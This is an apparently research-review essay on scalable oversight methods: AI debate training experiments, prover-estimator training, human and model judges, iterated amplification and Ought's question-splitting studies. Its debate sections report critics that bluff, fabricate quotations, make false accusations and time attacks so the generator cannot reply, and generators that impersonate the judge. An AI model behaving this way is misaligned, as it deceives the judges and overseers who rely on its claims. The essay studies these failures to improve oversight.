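The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it writes and can tailor its attack, while the generator has to write something that will survive any critique. This helps explain why the critic dominated the preliminary runs without a word limit, in which the generator's accuracy collapsed.

In the main runs, critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic's prompt stated the limit, and each word over it reduced the critic's reward. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning or the generator's solution. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the generator remained accurate. Nobody has shown that the method works with longer critiques.

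In theory a critic only has to point to one false step, which takes few words. But convincing a weak judge that it is false can take many more, particularly if the error is subtle. A word limit low enough to prevent bluster could therefore also stop the critic from explaining a real flaw.

The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffing, making up quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the generator of misreading the problem. The judge still did better than without a critic.

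Letting the generator reply to the critique helped this weak judge further, bringing the generator's accuracy close to what debate had achieved with the normal judge. The replies were poorly argued, since the generator also began writing in capital letters and making accusations. Replies made no difference with the normal judge.

A concurrent project, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, found that accuracy can rise while judge hacking gets worse. The team trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on MATH, a collection of competition problems. With a weak judge, the generator became more accurate under debate than without a critic, though less accurate than under RLVR. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked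 it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem, so it only needs better solutions to score higher than worse ones. A judge that rejects nearly everything can still provide a useful signal if it rejects bad solutions a little more often than good ones. However, that signal could disappear with further training, and the published results come from a single random seed.

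The tasks also differed. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of MATH, and the team limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model worked on harder problems without such a limit. These differences make it hard to tell why one project found less judge hacking with debate and the other found more.

Competition between models can also go wrong in other designs. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* describes "debate hacking" both when models defend opposing positions and when they try to reach agreement.

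### When a critic gives the judge something useful

A critic can help only if it notices errors that the judge would miss and the judge uses what it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested both conditions on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. They prompted the models without training them. The judge saw the full problem and proposed solution. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

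The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge handles correct solutions and how well it handles incorrect ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1, percentage points) | Judge checked the solution itself, in debates |
|---|---|---|---|
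| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |

The checking rates come from a review of correct verdicts. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, while in the other two it was no better. When they had a critic, the judges in those two pairs also checked less themselves and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. All five pairs had a model that was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this was not enough for a pair to benefit.

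Where debate helped, it did so mostly by keeping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In training, accepting a wrong solution is worse than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the wrong solution instead of only withholding a reward. The whole gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing.

The two conditions are a plausible hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish them as a rule. In a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers added mathematics, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One of the new gains, with the gpt-oss judge on mathematics, is weaker than it looks. The judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution and no argument. The consultant's defence had misled the judge, and adding a critic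 only corrected for that.

A commenter on the post objected that because the critic is free to agree, the setup is a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version is not adversarial. Their results therefore support asking a strong model to check an answer before a weaker one grades it. They are less informative about critics rewarded for persuading the judge that every answer is wrong.

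An experiment in the DeepMind study suggests that convincing the judge is harder for a critic than recognising wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues froze the generator's solutions and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unwilling to change its mind.

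The scoring rule probably made the judge's job harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with an error can still end in the right answer. Even after the critic exposed a bad step, the judge might have needed to solve the problem itself to reach a verdict. In theory, debate helps because the judge has to check only a small disputed point, so this setup lost some of that advantage.

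### Does the critic need training?

Training the critic is where most of the trouble with judge hacking comes from, so it would be convenient if a prompted critic did just as well. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training called best-of-N. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge then gave the probability J(a, c) that solution a was right after reading critique c. The generator wants the solution that holds up best against the strongest critique:

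$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

Choosing the extreme solution and critique corresponds to unlimited optimisation. To apply less pressure, one can draw n solutions at random, with replacement, and keep the one the judge likes best. If there are N solutions and rank N is the judge's favourite, the solution with rank k wins with probability

$$P(k) = \left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

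With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite wins about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. The same method can strengthen the critic separately, which is difficult when one model learns both roles.

Selecting solutions on the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy on programming problems, another case of judge hacking, but adding a critic reversed the effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference on programming problems, logic puzzles or formal mathematical proofs. A rebuttal from the generator improved accuracy on the programming problems and logic puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. On the proofs, giving the generator more time to think worked better than debate.

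Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that it is essential to train the critic and the generator together. In their preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the generator did no better than the baseline without a critic, or did worse.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that best-of-N can only select from what a model already writes. Over a long training run, a generator can develop a trick that it would almost never have used at the start, such as impersonating the judge, and then apply it to every problem. A fixed critic can't adapt to it. Best-of-N also treats each problem separately, so it can't show a trick spreading from one problem to another.

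The main analysis of the best-of-N experiment also covered only 28 problems. Its debaters had to answer without private reasoning, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, which gave the judge good reason to distrust them. Gould and colleagues leave open whether to optimise the critic, and suggest that a benefit might appear on harder problems.

### An attempt at prover-estimator training

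All of these experiments used short exchanges about a whole answer, but the newer theory requires a prover that splits claims into subclaims and an estimator that assigns each a probability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in these roles on QuALITY questions. They mostly used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion.

The estimator was trained to minimize its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. Guessing 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25. Stronger commercial models provided the judgments used as the truth for the simplest subclaims. The prover earned reward for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

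Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. The estimator's scores kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's reward remained negative or close to zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5.

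Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They describe the failures as structural rather than a result of small scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts as limitations. If the prover can't split a claim sensibly, the experiment can't test whether the incentives favour honesty. The results are therefore better evidence about the ability these roles require than about the theory, and a stronger model might well do better. Guan and Hou did not claim to have refuted the protocol, and their experiment never reached the obfuscated arguments that the protocol is meant to defeat.

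### People and models as judges

The training experiments all used model judges, on the assumption that a weaker model can stand in for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human judges with weaker models. The study included 507 people across five experimental conditions and covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, prompted but not trained further, argued for assigned sides, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn.

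Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028). With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group happened to start lower and so had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

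Results varied among the model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though not quite significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Two models that did not improve significantly under normal conditions did improve when Carro and colleagues first gave half of the judges false beliefs about the topic. The summary "Weaker AI models do not" is therefore too broad.

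The comparison between people and models is also uneven. Most model judges answered more than four in five questions correctly before the debate, whereas people started below chance. Debate therefore had few model errors to correct and many chances to introduce new ones. Still, the results suggest debates that help people may not help model judges, and vice versa. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had earlier studied human and model judges with strong prior beliefs and found debate promising for contested subjects.

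Adding more model judges did not solve the problem. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones. In panels of different models, incorrect minorities gave in more often, and discussion made the seven-member panels more accurate. A developer that wants a panel instead of a single judge should probably use different models rather than copies of one.

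### Debate as a research experiment

Debate has advanced from a toy demonstration in 2018 to research experiments on language models. Researchers have trained models on it from start to finish, and in at least one careful set of runs, debate kept the judge useful for longer than training without a critic did. The evidence is strongest for a short critique of a complete solution, which is a much simpler game than the ones the theory analyses. It doesn't show whether long exchanges can narrow a dispute to something a weak judge can settle. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of debates that aren't structured to narrow the dispute in this way.

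Every training run so far has used questions with known answers. On a fuzzy task, such as judging a research plan, a false critique may be much harder to tell from a sound one because the judge can't check it by calculation. Kenton and colleagues suggest training a smaller model and judge on fuzzy tasks while a more capable model, kept out of training, scores the results in place of an answer key. This would be the closest available test of the case debate was designed for, though its results would be only as reliable as the more capable model's scores.

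## Iterated amplification: the algorithm and the little that was built

Unlike debate, iterated amplification has no opposing sides. Copies of one model help a person by working on separate parts of a question. Amplification means combining many calls to a model into a slower but more capable system, and distillation means training one model to imitate that system. The algorithm alternates between the two:

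1. A person, H, receives a question.
2. H writes a sub-question, and a copy of the current model X answers it. H does this several times.
3. H combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training makes X more likely to give that answer directly, without H or the other copies.
5. The process starts again with the improved X.

Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the person and the copies working together. One round is then

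$$X_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\left(\text{Amplify}^H(X_n)\right)$$

### One question through two rounds

One of the paper's examples is comparing two designs for a public transit system. Suppose a model X₀ has learned from people to answer small questions, such as how much a particular tram line cost to build.

In the first round, H gets medium-sized questions, such as which of two designs would cost less. H asks one copy of X₀ what a past project similar to the first design cost, asks a second copy the same about the second design, and asks a third how local conditions differ. H then works out an answer, and does the same for questions about the designs' usefulness and risks. The next model, X₁, learns to give such answers in one step.

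In the second round, H gets the whole question and asks three copies of X₁ about cost, usefulness and risk. H then has to make value judgements, such as how much extra money shorter waiting times are worth. X₂ learns to answer the whole question and, if all goes well, to weigh the considerations as H would.

The answer from X₂ stands in for 13 pieces of thinking: one by H in the second round, three by H in the first, and nine by X₀. With k sub-questions per question and n rounds, the number of pieces is

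$$\frac{k^{n+1}-1}{k-1}$$

Splitting each question into three sub-questions for ten rounds produces a tree of 88,573 questions, including the original. Iterated amplification doesn't have to run the whole tree, because each round calls only a few copies of the latest model.

There is no answer key at any point. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines answers.

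### The ideal that training approximates

HCH is an idealised version of this tree, in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The name is recursive and stands for "Humans Consulting HCH":

$$\text{HCH}(q) = \text{H's answer to } q \text{ when H can put questions to HCH}$$

The case for iterated amplification rests on two hopes about HCH. According to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary that Christiano partly reviewed, one hope is that some people could solve any relevant problem, given enough time and helpers. The other is that HCH would be safe because people understand and approve of each step.

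The definition of HCH doesn't always determine an answer, as a commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) pointed out. For example, if H passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, any answer satisfies the definition. A tree of limited depth avoids this problem because the people at the bottom have to answer without help.

### Two conditions for safety

Christiano calls a model aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it makes mistakes. The safety argument works by induction. If the first model is aligned, and amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, then every later model is aligned too.

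Each round of the loop must also improve the model, which means amplification has to add more ability than distillation loses.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was good evidence in 2017 that such a loop can produce very capable systems. It used 1,600 steps of search to choose each move, then trained its network to predict the moves the search had chosen. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called this a proof of concept for his strategy. But each game of Go has a winner, which provides a measure of whether the program is improving. One commenter on the post agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for the 2018 experiment.

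### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could learn without an outside measure of success. They used five problems with exact answers, but did not use those answers in training. They replaced the person with a scripted expert, a short program written to split each problem.

| Task | Question | How the expert split it | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repeats of the same reshuffle? | Do half the repeats, then the other half | 7,000 |
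| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier ones? | Ask for the values of the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
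| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

For permutation powering, let σ be the reshuffle. The expert used the rule

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\left(\sigma^k(x)\right)$$

with one extra step for odd numbers. It could work out two or three repeats by looking them up, so the model X learned these first. The expert could then get four to seven repeats by consulting X, and once X had learned those, eight to fifteen. Five such stages cover everything up to 63.

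To avoid consulting the expert for every training example, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict how the expert would split questions and combine answers. This second model and X then produced the answers from which X learned. These steps ran in parallel, without clear boundaries between rounds. With a human expert, this would save a lot of labour.

X learned all five tasks nearly as fast as a model trained on the true answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the aim was to match this supervised learning with less information, not to beat it. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question, but it used at most 24,000 calls to the expert, while supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers. If this ratio held for real work, a company could afford to pay people to split questions even where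 paying them to answer enough questions would be far too expensive.

The experiment is decent evidence that the loop can be stable, which was not obvious, since X was trained toward a target that depended on X itself. It is much weaker evidence about the proposal as a whole. The expert always split questions correctly, and direct lookup gave true answers to its most basic questions, such as where one reshuffle sends an item. The expert could also run simple checks that would not be available to people splitting up a question about transit policy. For shortest paths, it asked X for the first point on the path, compared the reply with an alternative and kept the better one.

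The experiments also did not test the condition that alignment must survive each round, because a model that computes shortest paths has no aims that could noticeably go wrong. Christiano and colleagues trained X to imitate answers, but they suspected that many important applications would instead train X to maximise a reward learned from the amplified system. That approach would risk reward hacking.

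OpenAI said in 2018 that it had not yet used real people but planned to. Later work did so in separate projects, as Ought tested people splitting up questions and OpenAI worked on summarising books.

### Compounding errors

Small error rates add up when an answer depends on many pieces that must all be right. With a 1% chance of error per piece, the 13 pieces in the transit example contain at least one error about 12% of the time. A tree of 88,573 pieces would almost certainly contain hundreds of errors. Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of depth in the 2018 experiment, because an answer at one level required several correct answers from the level below.

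Christiano's reply was "reliability amplification", in which several copies answer each sub-question and the majority decides. If the copies' errors are independent, seven copies voting on each piece would get all 88,573 pieces right about 97% of the time.

But an input that confuses one copy of a model will often confuse all of them, and then voting doesn't help. The proposed remedy, "security amplification", is to split questions so finely that each copy receives only a little information. This assumes that the inputs which reliably cause serious failures are complicated. I don't find this very reassuring, because a short question can be misleading too, and very fine splitting makes the next problem worse.

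### Thinking that does not split up

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, asked how a team of helpers who each work for one day could invent an advanced method of training neural networks. Each helper starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. The method requires a real understanding of calculus, which no helper has time to acquire.

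The team might succeed anyway because each member follows rules whose overall purpose nobody understands. Yudkowsky compared this to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written instructions. That person can't use the replies to order the food they like. Similarly, well-meaning helpers can't direct a plan that none of them understands, so a team of aligned members can still be misaligned as a whole.

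Christiano, whose replies appear in the same post, agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. But he argued that misalignment results from particular kinds of optimisation, and that one could start with weak models free of these and combine them without introducing any. He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be split up, and wanted to settle it by experiment.

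The 2018 paper offers further replies. Amplification can work even if the splitting is very inefficient, because ten copies that do only slightly better than one still give the model something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that people can't do in parallel. And the trained model doesn't have to reason the way the tree did, so it may find a quicker method. These replies address efficiency, but not the possibility that some insight never appears anywhere in the tree. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano listed parts of thinking that amplification can't handle among the obstacles that might completely defeat his approach.

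Tasks would be easier to split if each helper had more time. The unanswered forum question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* argues on this basis that Ought's disappointing results with small, quick pieces need not rule out the method. But longer pieces mean fewer examples to train on. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano had limited the helpers to a day because there would not be enough data if each example took a person a month.

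### Aims that change during distillation

A model can learn to give the right answers in training without acquiring the aims of the system it imitates. Inner alignment is the question of whether a model's aims match its training objective. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, complained that most earlier work had focused on choosing a good objective and neglected this question.

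Yudkowsky thought exact imitation would largely solve the problem, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the original. But imitating someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that plays Go just like a particular historical master is harder to build than one that beats him. A model able to imitate people that well would already be powerful, and someone would have to train it safely before the loop could start. If the imitation only has to fool a human observer, it could differ from the original in any way the observer can't detect.

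Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and relied instead on a stronger overseer. The amplified system should be more capable than the model it trains, so it might understand that model's reasoning, especially with access to the model's internal workings. He called this "informed oversight". It would have to be combined with ways of finding the rare situations in which a model behaves badly. He considered both problems hard, and said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

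This seems to me the most serious objection. Researchers can measure compounding errors and test whether people can split up a question, but a change in a model's aims might not show in its answers until the model could act on it. Informed oversight also requires the overseer to know what the model knows, which is roughly the problem that ELK later posed without solving.

The remedies also can't slow a model down too much, because Christiano wanted aligned models to compete with unaligned ones. He thought that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost fatal to the plan. The twofold overhead in the 2018 experiment was well below that, but the experiment didn't include voting among copies or inspection of the model's reasoning.

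### How Christiano's optimism changed

In 2017 Christiano thought the chance was "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents. Until the middle of that year, he thought it plausible that something like iterated amplification would work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he believed it needed more fundamental new ingredients. The paper reporting the only dedicated experiment came out that October, after Christiano, its lead author, had begun to doubt the algorithm.

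Christiano worried mainly about knowledge that comes from large amounts of data. A translation model, for instance, learns patterns from millions of sentences, and no person could justify those patterns step by step. He had hoped that this learning could take place inside the tree, with helpers summarising the evidence in different parts of the data. But the summaries would be too large for the model to memorise, and recomputing them for every answer would take too much work. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found in debate gave him another reason to doubt that very large trees could work.

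This supports the view that the method was immature, although Christiano's standard was unusually strict. He treated any story of how an algorithm might fail as plausible until someone ruled it out, and he could tell such a story for every version of iterated amplification. Irving, who wanted something good enough to work in practice, was less worried. Christiano also denied that he later returned to theory because he had concluded that the algorithms weren't ready. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he describes iterated amplification as one of the techniques that had long interested him as ways to overcome the basic difficulties of RLHF.

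### Later claims to have built it

In April 2025 Deep Cogito, a start-up founded by former Google employees, released five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. According to its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the company trained them by iterated distillation and amplification, which it called an "alignment strategy". It started from existing Llama and Qwen models, let them spend more computation on each answer, and trained them to produce the improved answers directly. A small team did this in about 75 days.

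If this counts as iterated amplification, the proposal has reached production use, and did so earlier than debate. The loop is the same, but Deep Cogito amplifies the model with techniques such as having it reason at length, check its answers and produce several attempts. In the 2018 proposal, a person split questions and combined the results, and that person was the source of the model's goals. Deep Cogito describes no such person. The company presents its method as a way to escape the limits of a human overseer. Christiano also wanted to escape those limits, but by making the overseer more capable.

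The announcement reports scores on standard benchmarks but no test of alignment. Higher scores show that a was larger than d, but not that the process preserved the models' aims.

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), which introduced models with up to 671 billion parameters, compares the method to AlphaGo and explains how it differs from the usual training of reasoning models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Training them with RLVR is also a loop in which a model learns from its own best work, because it makes successful attempts more likely. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* notes that researchers had explored the main ideas before OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made them popular.

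Deep Cogito complains that this training mostly teaches models to search for longer. It wanted its models to make better first guesses, so it trained several to answer well without writing out their reasoning. It also gave the largest one feedback on the reasoning itself, and reports that this model's reasoning chains are 60% shorter than DeepSeek R1's. Distillation in the 2018 algorithm also discards the intermediate steps, so in this respect Deep Cogito's method is closer to that algorithm than the training of most reasoning models is.

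The systems differ most in how they decide that one answer is better than another:

| System | Source of better answers | What decides that they are better |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Search through possible moves | Who wins the game |
| Iterated amplification | A person consulting copies of the model | How the person splits questions and combines answers |
| Reasoning models trained with RLVR | Long reasoning and many attempts | A program that checks the final answer |
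| Deep Cogito's models | Long reasoning, checking and several attempts | Only partly disclosed |

Christiano and colleagues used this difference to distinguish iterated amplification from expert iteration, which is the general form of AlphaGo Zero's training and depends on an external objective. By that definition, RLVR belongs with expert iteration because it relies on answers that can be checked. Iterated amplification was meant for questions whose answers can't be checked.

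Deep Cogito says that it also uses its method outside mathematics and coding. If the model's own judgement determines what counts as better there, the method resembles an example Yudkowsky imagined, in which a Go network's moves improve when it runs for longer, up to a point. Training the network repeatedly on its own longer runs would eventually stop helping, because nothing outside it would show whether its play was still improving. Nothing outside it would reveal a mistaken aim either, and each round could pass that aim on to the next.

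In its v2 announcement, Deep Cogito acknowledges that its approach still needs techniques for reliably supervising systems much smarter than people, which iterated amplification was meant to provide. The company's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) credits feedback on reasoning steps and does not mention iterated amplification, though SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) still lists it among the company's training methods.

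Because the models are open, outsiders could test whether they are more or less honest than the Llama and Qwen models they started from. This would be useful, but it would test the loop without a person in it. Testing Christiano's proposal would require people who direct every round and a way to tell whether the model's aims had changed between rounds.

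## Ought's experiments on splitting questions into parts

Iterated amplification can only work if people can split hard questions into small parts that others solve separately. The hypothesis that they can is called factored cognition, and testing it doesn't require training a model. In 2018 Ought was a new non-profit, founded by former Stanford researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller, that planned to study deliberation and amplification. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave it $525,000 that year, and Christiano also gave it money.

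In the strict form of the hypothesis, each part has to make sense on its own. Someone solving one part of a physics problem shouldn't need to know that the problem is about physics. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, everyone knows what the team is trying to do.

Ought used people because the language models of the time couldn't do the work, and it planned to replace them with models later. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes two attempts with GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. One system split trivia questions into parts, searched Google for each part and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On estimation questions, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, the model split the question the same way a person did 15% of the time.

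### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

Most of the early experiments ran on Mosaic, a web app that Ought built for the purpose. A participant opened a workspace containing one question, and either answered it or wrote sub-questions. The software gave each sub-question to someone else, who worked on it in the same way in a separate workspace. The answers then went back to the workspaces where the sub-questions were written, until someone could answer the original question.

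By July 2018, Ought had tried splitting questions into parts only informally, with one person doing all the steps, and it acknowledged that it should already have run simple group tests (Ought, 2018). Late that year it ran seven one-hour group sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

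The groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It also found that the time limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters they could read and write.

The slowness of splitting questions into parts does limited damage to iterated amplification, because the trained model learns to answer in one step. But it makes every training example slow to produce.

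### Programming in relay

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a second project, in which programmers worked on mathematical puzzles one after another instead of in a tree of questions. Each had ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to the next person. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

This result is less clearly a failure than it sounds, because the volunteers spent only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so the volunteers spent barely enough time on many of the problems for anyone to solve them. Some volunteers could not have solved them alone either.

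One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document and needed the whole ten minutes to read it. They made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a mistake in a single line of code survived to the end. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes.

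### From answering questions to judging answers

In March 2019 Ought switched its participants from producing answers by splitting questions to judging answers that way. There is little point in rebuilding answers from small pieces where experts can already answer well. Judging is also often easier than answering, and the judgments can serve as a reward for training a model. Ought had also found that producing answers to any interesting question required extremely large trees of sub-questions.

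In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who chose between the two experts' replies in the same way. Nobody could lie about quotations. This is close to debate, except that in debate one judge normally sees the whole exchange.

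These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 22 participants, and never produced a verdict. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to explore, as debaters do. It had hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but many of their strategies worked only for this game. In October 2019 Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

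### Judging arguments about film reviews

The last and most careful experiment used shorter arguments. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had its employees read reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert and write one claim about each review that was clearly true or clearly false. They supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second employee or other expert added quotations that undermined it. Each participant judged a single step, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim, and answered with a probability.

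At least four people judged each step. To combine their judgements, Ought took a chosen percentile p of the probabilities for each step s, written Q_p(s), and accepted the claim only if the weakest step exceeded a threshold t:

$$\min_{s} Q_p(s) > t$$

After seeing the data, Ought chose p and t separately for each row below to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true.

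| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Separate steps, with subclaims and quotations | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so judging in steps did better than chance. However, the result depended heavily on the settings. With two other choices of p and t, accuracy in the last row fell to 59% and 55%.

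The best setting for separate steps used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, which almost lets the most sceptical judge of each step decide. Each argument received about 32 judgements, so one very sceptical participant could cause a true claim to be rejected. Under the same rule, a larger tree would reject even more true claims unless individual judgements became more reliable, which is a problem for Ought's hope that deeper trees would be more accurate.

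Many errors came from the rules of the experiment. In one case, the false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film banned in China had spread its political statement around the world. The reviewer was actually glad about its artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims supported the political part, but judges overlooked this, and the critic couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, which can't show that something is missing.

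Other errors are less clearly due to the rules. A reviewer may praise a film through two paragraphs of description without ever saying it is good, and a few short quotations can't convey the effect of the whole passage. Ought expected larger trees to help with this but did not test them.

### A failed hypothesis or a failed test?

An experiment would count against factored cognition only if capable, practised people could solve a question as a whole but still failed, with plenty of time, when they split it into parts. None of Ought's experiments met these conditions. The SAT sessions ended too early, the relay mixed strong and weak programmers, the largest music-review tree never finished, and the film-review judges disagreed so much that the settings largely determined the result.

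The groups should be compared with one member working under the same limits because, as Christiano and colleagues had argued, a group only has to do slightly better than that. Ought came closest to testing this in the film experiment, which compared arguments made in separate steps with arguments made in a single step. Judges got 34 of 49 claims right with separate steps and 33 of 51 with a single step, but some judges in the separate-steps condition also saw more text. These results are no evidence of a gain from separate steps, though the experiment was too small to rule one out.

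Still, motivated people worked on this for two years without clear success, even on questions about a one-page review. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, and somewhat stronger evidence that people don't quickly learn to split questions well.

### Wentworth's case against splitting problems

In a 2022 post that he labelled a deliberately one-sided rant, alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that Ought's results were predictable from ordinary working life. He said companies struggle to divide up mental work well, even though they have strong financial reasons to do so. For example, a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in law.

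Supporters of amplification often reply that a tree of well-meaning copies would have no office politics, but Wentworth thought good intentions wouldn't be enough. If a helper low in the tree ignores its question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, others may pass the message up because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top could be the most persuasive out of an enormous number.

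Wentworth accepted that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But an alignment method based on splitting has to handle every part of every important problem, and a single part that doesn't split well could ruin the result.

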